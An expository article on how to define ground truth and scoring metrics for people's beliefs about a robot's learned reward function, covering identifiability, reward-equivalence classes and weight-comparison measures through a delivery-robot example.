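# Defining the ground truth for scoring people's beliefs about a robot's learned reward function

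## What does it mean to score a person's belief about a learned reward?

Reward learning is a branch of robotics in which a robot works out what to do from people's guidance, without a programmer spelling out the goal. The robot learns a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number, higher for better, and then plans its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. In a related line of research, researchers study whether the people around such a robot understand the reward function it has learned. They show people the robot at work, or explain its reward to them, then ask them questions and mark the answers. Marking requires an answer key, which is hard to write for a reward function because two functions can look quite different and still be equivalent, and because some learned rewards contain nothing that a person could name.

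### How a robot comes to have a reward function

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes someone on a factory floor who wants to teach a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The teacher can guide the arm by hand through the whole task, which roboticists call a demonstration. If the arm later brings the leg in at the wrong angle, the teacher can make a correction by pushing the arm to fix just that part of the motion. The teacher can also watch a few attempts and rank them. The learning algorithm uses all of this as evidence of what the teacher wants, and looks for a reward function that scores the teacher's version higher than the alternatives.

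Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat each of these kinds of guidance as a judgement that one course of behaviour is at least as good as another. Even an emergency stop fits, since whoever presses the button would rather have the robot stand still than carry on. Each judgement rules out the reward functions that would rank the two behaviours the other way round, but many candidates usually remain. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some of this ambiguity unresolved.

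A robot can learn the wrong reward from a teacher who did nothing obviously wrong. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot then keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop. From the demonstrations alone, it could not tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just focused on the cup. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, point out that people judge a task by the aspects that matter to them. If the robot's description of the task omits one of those aspects, the robot may also learn the wrong reward, however careful the teaching was.

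### Why the teacher needs to know

A teacher who doesn't know about the laptop problem will probably keep demonstrating upright cups instead of giving the few extra demonstrations that could fix it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) describes a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned, and surveys ways to close it. In its example, a person is teaching a car to drive on highways. Without feedback, the person shows the car a bit of everything, but once it is clear that the car is unsure about merging, they can concentrate on that.

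In the simulations in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), a teacher who knew exactly what the robot had learned so far needed about half as many rounds as a robot choosing its own questions. When four teachers took turns, each unaware of what the others had taught, they lost part of this advantage. Mirenzi and Admoni imagine a family teaching a household robot to set the table, where one person teaches the cutlery, another corrects the position of the mug, and the first then teaches the mug again. They also tested a remedy with 101 people. The robot showed its teacher a pair of behaviours chosen to correct the teacher's picture of what it had learned, and its reward ended up closer to the intended one than it did without these demonstrations.

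### The wish, the robot and the belief about the robot

The laptop story involves three different things. The *intended reward* is what the teacher wanted the robot to learn, which is to keep the cup upright, avoid collisions and stay well clear of the laptop. The *learned reward function* is what the robot acquired and tries to maximise, and it gives the laptop little or no weight. The *reward belief* is what a person thinks the learned reward function is. Mirenzi and Admoni use a separate symbol for each, and they use "drift" to mean a mismatch between the robot's actual state of learning and the teacher's model of it.

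A person's belief about a robot's learned reward is correct if it matches the reward function the robot learned, even if the robot learned the wrong thing. Suppose a teacher tried to teach a robot to stay away from laptops, but the learned reward has no penalty for going near them. If the teacher believes there is a penalty, that belief matches the intended reward but is wrong about the robot. Scoring against the intended reward would mark the teacher correct, even though the teacher may act on the belief and leave a laptop in the robot's path. A passer-by who has only watched the robot and concludes that its reward doesn't penalize going near laptops is right.

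How well the robot does its job matters, but it is a separate measurement from the accuracy of a person's belief, since a person can have an accurate belief about a bad reward. Habibian and colleagues list the first among measures of the robot's performance, where the usual methods take the squared distance between the learned and desired parameters, or the reward lost by acting on the learned parameters instead of the desired ones. They treat measures of the person's mental model separately, and warn that no one can observe a mental model directly, only infer it from what people say and do. The two kinds of measurement are easy to confuse because both can use the same distance formula. Comparing the learned parameters with the ones the teacher wanted scores the robot, while comparing them with a person's guess about what the robot learned scores the person.

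### A delivery robot

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses a small example that is helpful for defining terms. A robot must carry a package across a grid to its destination. Some squares are muddy, and there may be a station where it can recharge its battery.

A *state* is a snapshot of the situation, covering such things as where the robot stands and where the mud is. An *action* is a single move. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that a run produces, and a *policy* is a rule that tells the robot what to do in each state. A *feature* is a measurable property of what is happening, here whether the robot crossed mud, whether it recharged and whether it took a step. Each feature has a *weight*, the number by which the reward multiplies it. With φ for the list of features and w for the list of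 weights, the reward is

R = w · φ

where the dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Lee and colleagues give the robot weights in the proportions −3 for mud, +3.5 for recharging and −1 for each step. Taken at face value, that makes

R = −3 × (mud) + 3.5 × (recharge) − 1 × (step)

with every feature equal to 1 when the thing happens and 0 when it doesn't.

The *return* is the total reward along a trajectory. Many models shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so a reward now is worth more than the same reward ten steps later. The delivery robot example is easier to follow without discounting. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return.

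Suppose the direct route takes four steps and crosses one patch of mud, for a return of −4 − 3 = −7. If going round the mud adds two steps, that route's return is −6, and the robot goes round. If going round adds four steps, the return is −8, and the robot walks through the mud. A person who has seen only the short detour knows that mud carries a penalty but not how large it is. Lee and colleagues remark that this person might reasonably expect the robot to make the long detour too. The person can put an upper limit on the penalty only after seeing the robot walk through the mud. Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. Robots use it to learn from people, and Lee and colleagues assume that people do something similar when they watch robots.

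The delivery robot is an easy case because its reward can be divided into features, which isn't true of every learned reward. Mehta and Losey, for instance, use a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a number, with no weight for "angle of the chair leg."

### What goes into a score

Scoring a person's belief about a learned reward requires choosing what to ask the person, what to compute from the learned reward as the *ground truth*, and how to compare the person's answer with it. Lee and colleagues told their 216 participants which features mattered but not their weights, showed them some demonstrations, and then had them draw the path the robot would take on maps they had not seen. The ground truth was the optimal trajectory, and a drawn path scored one point if it was optimal and zero otherwise.

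Each of these choices can vary independently of the others. Suppose a participant draws the four-step detour, but the robot would go through the mud. All-or-nothing scoring gives that answer zero. Scoring by lost return might treat it as a near miss, because the drawn path has a return of −8 and the robot's has −7. The ground truth also doesn't have to take the same form as the answer. An experimenter can ask people to estimate the reward weights, compute the best path under those weights, and compare that path with the robot's.

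Choosing the question includes choosing which situations to ask about, and this can change the score a lot. Lee and colleagues sorted their test maps by difficulty, counting a map as hard if few of the weightings a person might plausibly hold would lead to the right path. After the same demonstrations, the same participants drew the optimal path on 86 percent of the easy maps, 71 percent of the medium ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. Either 86 or 40 percent would be a fair report of how often people understood the robot, but neither figure is much use without a description of the maps.

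A correct belief about the reward seems to be nearly enough for predicting the robot's behaviour correctly, but it isn't necessary, so someone can pass a test of prediction and still fail a test of belief. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, ran a path-prediction study with a very similar package-carrying robot and found that the participants whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning predicted best. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, studied algorithms rather than robots and report 97.5 percent accuracy among people whose mental model fully matched the algorithm's true objective. But 8 percent of their participants got at least 80 percent of the predictions right with a model that matched it poorly or not at all.

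### Four people and one robot

Now imagine four people who have watched the delivery robot for a while. Each has formed a definite belief about its reward.

| | Mud | Recharge | Step | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | −3 | +3.5 | −1 | nothing |
| Ana | −6 | +7 | −2 | nothing |
| Ben | −2.1 | +3.5 | −1 | nothing |
| Carla | −4.1 | +3.5 | −1 | nothing |
| Dev | −3 | +3.5 | −1 | +1 for each step nearer the destination, −1 for each step away |

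None of Ana's numbers match the robot's, but she is right that crossing mud is as bad for the robot as taking three steps. Whether she has made a mistake depends on whether the size of a reward means anything beyond its proportion to the other rewards.

Ben and Carla each have one weight wrong, by 0.9 and 1.1 respectively, in opposite directions. Measured by the weights, their errors are about the same size. But someone who has to share a path with the robot may care only about which patches of mud it will walk round, and it is not obvious from the table that Ben and Carla would predict that equally well.

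Dev has all three weights exactly right but believes the robot's reward includes a component that it doesn't contain. Taken literally, this is the worst error of the four, since the other three people at least have the right features. But there may be nothing the robot could do that would show Dev to be wrong.

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) noted that there was no standard way to assess how well a person understands a reward function, and proposed several assessments, each with its own question, ground truth and comparison. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), they used a suite of assessments and found that understanding fell as the number of features grew. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) ran a factor analysis on four such metrics, which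 pointed to two components, one for features and weights and one for policies. Habibian and colleagues (2023) still listed measuring people's understanding as an open question.

The ground truth for scoring a person's belief about a learned reward can be defined at three levels. At the reward level, it is the learned reward function itself, which the scorer compares with the function the person has in mind. At the preference level, it is the order in which the learned function ranks possible courses of behaviour, and the scorer checks whether the person's belief gives the same order. At the behaviour level, it is what the robot does when it maximises its reward, and the scorer checks whether the person's belief leads to the same actions.

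## When do two different reward functions count as the same answer?

Ana doubled every weight in the delivery robot's reward and Dev added a bonus for progress, yet both expect exactly the paths the robot takes. Whether their beliefs are correct depends on which differences between reward functions matter. Reward learning researchers have worked out much of the relevant mathematics while working on a different problem.

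A robot learning from a person can't see the person's reward function, only some of its effects. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function *partially identifiable* if several reward functions fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited. More demonstrations can't separate two rewards that would have produced the same demonstrations. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe constant rewards as trivial solutions to the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. If someone believes that the delivery robot's reward function is constant,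 no path the robot takes can refute that belief.

### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

Suppose the robot is five steps from its destination and the direct route crosses one patch of mud. A dry detour takes seven steps. Without discounting, the direct route has a return of −5 − 3 = −8 and the detour has a return of −7, so the robot takes the detour.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Ana's weights double the totals from −8 and −7 to −16 and −14. The detour still scores higher, and doubling won't change which route scores higher on any other map either.

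*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the robot moves from s to a new state s′, add the change in score to the reward:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 if later rewards count in full. Dev's bonus has this form when γ = 1. The potential of a square is minus its distance from the destination, so a step nearer raises it by 1 and a step away lowers it by 1.

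| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | −5 | −7 |
| Mud | −3 | 0 |
| Return under the robot's reward | −8 | −7 |
| Dev's bonus | 5 steps nearer: +5 | 6 steps nearer, 1 away: +5 |
| Return under Dev's reward | −3 | −2 |

The bonus adds 5 to both routes, so the difference between them is still 1. This would happen on any map, because each square's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, which cancels everything except the potentials of the first and last squares. Skalse and colleagues give the general formula γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) for the bonus gained over n steps from s₀ to sₙ. With γ = 1, that is 0 − (−5) = 5 for every route that starts five steps away and ends at the destination.

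*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping as a way to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. Potential shaping lets a programmer add small rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best. Distance from the goal is one of the potentials the paper discusses, and it traces some well-known "bugs" to bonuses that don't come from a potential. Suppose Dev had believed in the +1 for each step nearer but not in the −1 for each step away. He would then think that every extra pair of steps, one away and one back, lowers the total reward by 1 instead of 2. He would expect the robot to take a detour that adds four steps, but it would actually walk through the mud. The paper also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than potential shaping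 or positive scaling may lead to worse behaviour.

*Redistribution over successor states* needs an environment with some chance in it. The successor state is the state in which a move ends. If a move is equally likely to land on square A or square B, a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B has the same average as a reward of 1 for either. Redistribution covers every change that keeps these averages fixed, including any change to the reward for moves that can't happen, such as walking through a wall.

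*Optimality-preserving transformations* are the widest of these classes and contain the other three. They include any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal in every state. On a map where the only detour adds two steps, a mud penalty of 10 sends the robot round just as a penalty of 3 does. The formal definition asks for a function ψ that gives each state a value, such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

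for every state s and action a, where E is the average over the successor states s′. The two sides must be equal if action a was optimal under the old reward, and only then. That last condition excludes the zero reward, which makes the old best actions optimal but makes all the others optimal too. An answer key built on this definition would therefore mark "the robot doesn't care about anything" as wrong, whereas a key that only checked whether the robot's path was *among* the best ones would let it through.

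### An older rule about rescaling

Psychologists and economists faced the same issue long before robots learned rewards. In the 1940s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the transformations that preserve their information. Converting metres to feet requires only multiplication, while converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also requires adding a constant. The philosopher Patrick Suppes later argued that a numerical statement is meaningful only if no permissible rescaling changes whether it is true. "The temperature rose twice as much today as yesterday" passes this test, but "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails, since 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

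Economists use a number called utility to represent how much someone values an outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with a stated probability for each outcome. They showed that if someone's preferences are consistent in certain ways, they determine that person's utilities up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant.

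Preferences between lotteries give more information than a ranking of routes, because they depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between returns. The robot's reward function gives −7 for the seven-step detour, −8 for the muddy route and −5 for an imaginary dry route of five steps. It therefore makes the robot indifferent between the detour for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the dry route and a two-in-three chance of the muddy one, since ⅓ × (−5) + ⅔ × (−8) = −7. Ana's returns for the three routes, in the same order, are −14, −16 and −10, and Dev's are −2, −3 and 0, so both imply indifference at the same odds.

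Skalse and colleagues connect this result to reward functions by treating the return of a trajectory as its utility. Multiplying all returns by a positive number corresponds to positive scaling of the reward. Adding a constant to all returns corresponds to potential shaping in which every starting state has the same potential. The constant has to apply to the return of the whole trajectory, not to each step. Adding 1 to the reward for every step would cancel the delivery robot's step cost, and the robot would then walk any distance to avoid a patch of mud.

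Suppes's rule is useful for writing test questions. Suppose a researcher wants rewards that lead to the same behaviour to count as the same answer. "Does the robot get a bonus for moving closer to its destination?" is then a bad question, because the answer is yes for Dev's reward and no for the robot's, even though the two are equivalent. "How much does the robot lose by crossing mud?" is bad for the same reason, since Ana's reward is also equivalent to the robot's but gives a different answer. "Would the robot walk two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud?" has the same answer for all three rewards. In general, it seems safer to ask about trade-offs between whole routes than about the reward or penalty for a single event.

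### Sorting rewards by what they produce

Skalse and colleagues apply this idea to anything that one can compute from a reward function. For a given output f, such as the set of optimal policies, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are in the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Every reward function then belongs to exactly one class, and they call this division the *invariance partition* of f.

Different outputs give different partitions, and some are finer than others. An output f is "no more ambiguous" than another output g if any two rewards that agree on f also agree on g. Each class of f then fits inside a class of g. This is always true when g can be computed from f. It matters for experiments because information missing from an output is also missing from everything computed from it. If a researcher collects only drawings of the robot's best path, no scoring formula can separate Dev from someone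 who has the reward exactly right.

The table gives the results for five outputs in a fixed environment, excluding rewards for situations the robot can never reach. Four rows come from Skalse and colleagues, and the row on the order of all policies comes from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). "Same" means the change never affects the output.

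| Output | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution | Other optimality-preserving changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of each whole trajectory | can differ | same if all starting states have potential 0 | can differ | can differ |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | same | same if all starting states have equal potential | can differ | can differ |
| Noisy policy, with a known noise level | can differ | same | same | can differ |
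| Order of all policies, best to worst | same | same | same | can differ |
| Set of optimal policies | same | same | same | same |

Dev fails the first row because he would put the return of the direct route at −3 instead of −8. He passes the second as long as the robot always starts five steps away. If it could also start two steps away, the robot's reward would be higher for a dry two-step delivery than for a dry five-step one (−2 against −5), while Dev would score both at 0.

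The third row concerns robots that usually take the best action but sometimes take a worse one. In the common *Boltzmann* model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Suppose the robot commits to one of the two routes at the start and the noise parameter is 1. If the returns differ by 1, it chooses the detour about 73 percent of the time. With Ana's gap of 2, it would do so about 88 percent of the time. Someone who knew the noise level and watched hundreds of deliveries could therefore tell that Ana's numbers are too large. Without knowing the noise level they couldn't, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as making the robot less noisy. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons carry *more* information than perfectly reliable ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close the options are. They add that this depends heavily on the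 exact form of the noise.

Lotteries and noisy policies show that the partitions can't all be ranked from finest to coarsest. Preferences between lotteries can change when the reward is redistributed but not when it is rescaled, and the reverse is true of noisy policies. Redistribution can affect preferences between lotteries because a lottery can guarantee landing on square A, whereas a robot on a slippery floor can only choose a move, not where it lands.

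Having the same optimal policies is a weak form of agreement. Skalse and Abate prove that, in every environment except those with one state and two actions, some reward functions share their optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently. If the map had a third route, a dry one that takes nine steps, a robot with a mud penalty of 3 would prefer the seven-step detour, then the mud, then the nine-step route. With a penalty of 10, it would still prefer the detour but would rank the nine-step route above the mud. The difference would show in the robot's behavior only if the detour were blocked.

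### What the person could have known and what they need to know

In reward learning, these classes describe what an algorithm can't find out. Someone scoring beliefs about a robot, however, can look up the learned reward in the robot's memory or run it on any situation. The scorer still has to decide which departures from it to penalize. Skalse and colleagues' framework offers two ways to decide, because it uses the same partitions for both sources of data and applications.

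One option is to accept every reward function that would have produced what the person saw, and to deduct marks only for beliefs that this evidence rules out. The score then measures whether the person drew a reasonable conclusion. The other option is to accept every reward function that would lead the person to the right answer in the situations they will face, which measures whether the belief is good enough for its purpose.

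The two keys can score the same person differently. Suppose a visitor has only seen the robot make two-step detours round mud, which fits any penalty above 2, and concludes that the penalty is 5. Later the visitor wants to leave a bicycle in a muddy passage where the way round adds four steps. With a penalty of 5 the robot would go round, so the bicycle seems safe, but the actual penalty is 3 and the robot comes through the passage. The visitor's belief was fully correct under the key based on evidence but wrong under the key based on use.

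The two keys can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a screen shows a participant the robot's exact weights, and the participant later misremembers them as −6, +7 and −2. A key based on evidence would take off marks because the participant was shown the exact numbers, but a key based on use would not if the participant only needs to predict the robot's routes.

Skalse and colleagues give a condition for when a data source is good enough for an application, which researchers can use to check a study's design. If all the rewards that fit the evidence give the same answers in the test, a participant who reasons perfectly will get full marks. If they don't, even a perfect reasoner may lose marks, and a low average could mean either that people reasoned badly or that the demonstrations didn't give enough information to determine the answers. For the delivery robot, a researcher could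 check this before recruiting anyone by listing the weightings that fit the planned demonstrations and computing the best path for each on the test maps.

Counting two reward functions as the same answer when the demonstrations can't distinguish them is the fairer way to compare how well people reason, and it helps locate the fault when a belief is wrong. But it can give full marks to everyone in a study whose demonstrations taught them almost nothing. For deciding whether people understand a robot well enough to work next to it, whether the two functions produce the same behavior where the robot will be used should take priority. A wrong belief about that behavior can lead to the same accident whether or not the demonstrations could have corrected it.

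The theory's evidence classes are also smaller than those of real participants, because Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data, while a participant may see only five demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that conditions that guarantee a usable reward in new environments when the learner knows the complete policy do not guarantee one when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations.

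### Equivalent in one environment, opposite in another

Of the changes described above, only positive scaling is always harmless. Whether redistribution is harmless depends on the environment's *dynamics*, the probability that each action leads to each successor state. For potential shaping it depends on the discount factor, and for optimality-preserving changes it depends on both.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can be equivalent under one set of dynamics and have average rewards that differ by any amount under another. For example, a robot might move on a wet floor or a dry one. For any choice of one number per state and action, some second reward function is equivalent to the robot's on the wet floor, by redistribution, and has exactly the chosen numbers as its average rewards on the dry floor, for every state and action where the two floors behave differently. For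 each of those states and actions, the second reward function has to satisfy one equation for the wet floor and one for the dry floor. The two equations always have a common solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot on a slippery grid. When the floor is wet, a robot that tries to go right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives +1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and +2 for landing on either right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give 0 for a move straight up or down. On the wet floor, trying to go right yields an average reward of 1 under both, since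 (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching the robot there. On a dry floor, where the robot always lands where it intends to, a robot with the first reward function goes right and a robot with the second goes left.

A small change in the floor can cause a large disagreement. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, the maximum. They prove that however slightly the dynamics change, some rewards that were indistinguishable before are at distance 1 from each other afterwards.

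They prove the same for the discount factor, as long as the robot's actions affect where it ends up. Potential shaping can move reward from later to earlier, for example by adding 90 to one step and subtracting 100 from the next. The two cancel if γ = 0.9, because 0.9 × 100 = 90, but if γ = 0.8 they leave a surplus of 10, which may be enough to change what the robot does.

Dev's bonus has this weakness too. It is a flat +1 or −1, which is potential shaping only if γ = 1, so his belief is equivalent to the truth only if the robot doesn't discount. Suppose the robot discounts with γ = 0.8, the mud is on the last square before the destination, and walls force the detour to begin with a step away. Under the robot's reward, the direct route is worth about −4.90 and the detour −3.95, so the robot still takes the detour. Under Dev's, a step nearer has a reward of 0 and a step away has a reward of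 −2. The mud penalty is discounted to 3 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.54, which is less than the penalty of 2 for the detour's first step, so Dev would wrongly expect the robot to go through the mud.

People may well misjudge how much a robot discounts future reward, which could distort the reward they infer from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in what a learner assumes about the link between reward and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their results are about algorithms, but a person inferring a reward from behaviour has to make the same kind of assumptions.

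These are worst-case results, and they may overstate the danger for human beliefs. Few people would come up with a reward that punishes landing directly to the right and gives double reward for the diagonals. The theorem about changed dynamics also requires rewards that depend on where a move ends, so it doesn't apply if the reward can depend only on the current state and the chosen action, because such a reward can't be redistributed. Telling participants the features, as Lee and colleagues did with their package-carrying robot, restricts the possible beliefs even further, since only a few weights remain unknown. Skalse and Abate caution that such a restriction helps only if the true reward also satisfies it, which is easy to guarantee when the reward consists of three hand-written weights but hard when it is a neural network.

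Two of the changes, potential shaping and positive scaling, are harmless under any dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that, with the discount factor held fixed, two rewards rank all gambles over trajectories from the same starting state identically exactly when they differ by these two changes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls this kind of ambiguity representational and considers it superficial. It separates this from *experimental* ambiguity, which a learner can remove by observing behaviour in more environments. The distinction is a reasonable first guide for marking. It would be odd to penalise Ana for a difference that no environment could reveal, but the visitor's mud penalty of 5 is a real error that better-chosen maps would have exposed.

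A few environments may be enough to determine the reward. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider two noisy agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. If the two situations differ enough, in a sense they define precisely, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. Unlike Skalse and Abate, they assume that the reward doesn't depend on the successor state, which allows a much more optimistic result.

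In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments a learner should choose for demonstrations. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as the delivery robot's is. Their algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then picks whichever environment would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain and matter for behaviour elsewhere. In their experiments, it learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. The experiments had no human observers, but the principle is easy to apply to the visitor with the bicycle, who would have learned more from one map with a four-step detour than from any number of maps with two-step detours.

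## How is a belief scored against the reward function itself?

At the reward level, the scorer measures the distance between the reward function the person thinks the robot has and the one it learned. When both are lists of weights on the same features, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. However, the simple formulas can treat equivalent rewards as different, and some give a different score when a feature's units change, such as when steps are counted in tens. Distances between whole reward functions avoid most of these faults, but computing them requires more information about the environment and about what the person thinks.

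### Scores on features and weights

Write w for the robot's weights and v for the weights a person believes in, with n features. The squared error is

(w₁ − v₁)² + (w₂ − v₂)² + … + (wₙ − vₙ)²

Some researchers divide this by n, and others take its square root, which gives the straight-line distance between the two lists. *I Know What You Meant* (2020), for example, uses this distance to score a robot's estimate of what a person wants.

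The cosine compares only the directions of the two lists:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (‖w‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cosine is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, and −1 if the proportions match but every sign is reversed. Roboticists call this cosine "alignment". *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses it to measure how well a robot has learned a user's weights, but the formula works just as well for a person's guess about the robot's weights.

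The third score doesn't need numbers from the person at all. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah turn each reward function into a set. The set contains the features that matter and, for each pair of them, a statement of which has the larger weight. If H is the person's set and R is the robot's, then

overlap = (number of items in both H and R) / (number of items in H or R or both)

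Scoring a belief against the reward function itself has been proposed for two kinds of question. In free response, people describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, and researchers code the answers into features and comparisons. In feature sub-selection, people see a list of features, only some of which the robot uses. They pick the ones they think are relevant and give them relative weights.

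The six items in the delivery robot's set are three features and three comparisons. The comparisons could rank features by signed weight, which puts recharging (+3.5) above a step (−1) above mud (−3), or by importance, which puts recharging above mud above a step. It isn't obvious which to use, so the table gives both. In the table, Dev's progress bonus is a fourth feature, with a weight of 0 in the robot's reward function.

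| | Squared error | Cosine | Overlap, signed | Overlap, importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (everything doubled) | 22.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben (mud −2.1) | 0.81 | 0.986 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla (mud −4.1) | 1.21 | 0.988 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Dev (extra bonus) | 1 | 0.978 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ana scores by far the worst of the four on squared error, although her belief is equivalent to the truth, because squared error penalizes even a change of scale. The cosine ignores only scale, so Ana gets a perfect score on it but Dev comes last, although his belief is also equivalent to the truth if the robot doesn't discount. Ben scores better than Carla on squared error and worse on the cosine.

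The overlap score leaves out all magnitudes, including many that matter. Someone who thinks that mud is worth -100 to the robot and a recharge is worth +0.1 gets a perfect score on the signed version. So does someone who thinks the robot is rewarded for everything, with +1 for mud, +2 for a step and +3 for a recharge. The importance version would penalize both of these beliefs, but it would not penalize someone who has every sign backwards. A researcher who uses overlap should probably add the sign of each weight to the set.

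The score also depends on the number of features, because comparisons grow faster in number than features do. A person who overlooks one of three features and has everything else right scores 3/6 = 0.5, but overlooking one of eight gives 28/36 = 0.78. Overlap scores are therefore hard to compare between robots with different numbers of features.

Cosines can mislead in a different way, because they tend to look high. A person who doesn't know that the delivery robot's reward function penalizes mud, but has the other two weights right, still scores 0.77, which shouldn't be read as 77 percent correct. A person who thinks all the weights are zero gets no score, because the formula then divides by zero.

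Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) prove in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that unless the cosine is exactly 1, there is no limit on how much reward a robot could lose by acting on the estimated weights. The same is true for any squared error above zero. Suppose someone believes the delivery robot's mud penalty is 2.99 instead of 3, which gives a cosine above 0.99999. If a route has 1,000 patches of mud and a dry detour adds 2,995 steps, the robot would take the detour, but the person would expect it to wade through, which is worse by 5 under the robot's own reward. With a million patches and a proportionally longer detour, it is worse by 5,000. This is a worst case, but Wilde and Alonso-Mora also found only a weak correlation between the cosine and the reward collected in ordinary simulated tasks.

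### The cosine depends on the units

The scorer can write the same reward function in different units. If the step feature counts tens of steps, one step counts as 0.1 and the weight becomes −10, so each step still lowers the reward by 1. Ben's belief and the robot's reward are unchanged, but his cosine rises from 0.986 to 0.997.

The reason is that the step weight now makes up most of the length of both lists, and Ben has that weight right. His mistake about mud is the same size as before but affects the cosine less. Carla's cosine also rises, from 0.988 to 0.996, but Ben's is now higher. A study that ranked participants by cosine could reverse its ranking by changing how it counts steps.

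The other two scores also depend on units. Counting mud in tens of patches raises Ben's squared error from 0.81 to 81. Overlap can change because which feature matters more depends on the units. If one unit of mud were one and a half patches, the robot's mud weight would be −4.5 and Ben's −3.15. Mud would then be more important than recharging (3.5) for the robot but less important for Ben, and his overlap on the importance version would fall from 1 to 0.71.

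Scaling each weight vector to length 1, as Mirenzi and Admoni do, doesn't solve this, because the units have already affected the proportions by then. Comparing the rewards that the weights produce helps more. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) do this in *CRED* to score a robot's estimate of a person's reward. They compute the reward of each point on a grid of feature values under both sets of weights, then correlate the two lists of rewards. The grid covers the ranges that occur in sampled trajectories. In their user study, they told 25 participants what to prefer, such as keeping a robot arm away from electronics, so that the estimate could be checked against known weights.

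If the grid has the same number of evenly spaced values for every feature, this correlation equals the cosine calculated after multiplying each weight by its feature's range. Counting steps in tens makes the weight ten times larger and the range ten times smaller, so their product stays the same. If the maps have up to two patches of mud, one recharge and ten steps, Ben's score is 0.991 in any units. It would be 0.985 if the maps allowed only two steps, since mud would then account for more of the differences in reward. The score still depends on which situations the researcher chooses to test, but that choice is easier to defend than a choice of units.

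### Features that overlap

Suppose the robot takes exactly one second per step, and the feature list contains both steps and seconds. The robot's weights are −1 for steps and 0 for seconds. A person who believes the weights are 0 for steps and −1 for seconds assigns the same reward as the robot does to everything it can do, but their belief has a squared error of 2 (more than twice Ben's), a cosine of 0.955 and an overlap of one third. Weights of +9 per step and −10 per second are equally correct, because they also add up to −1, but their cosine with the robot's weights is 0.18.

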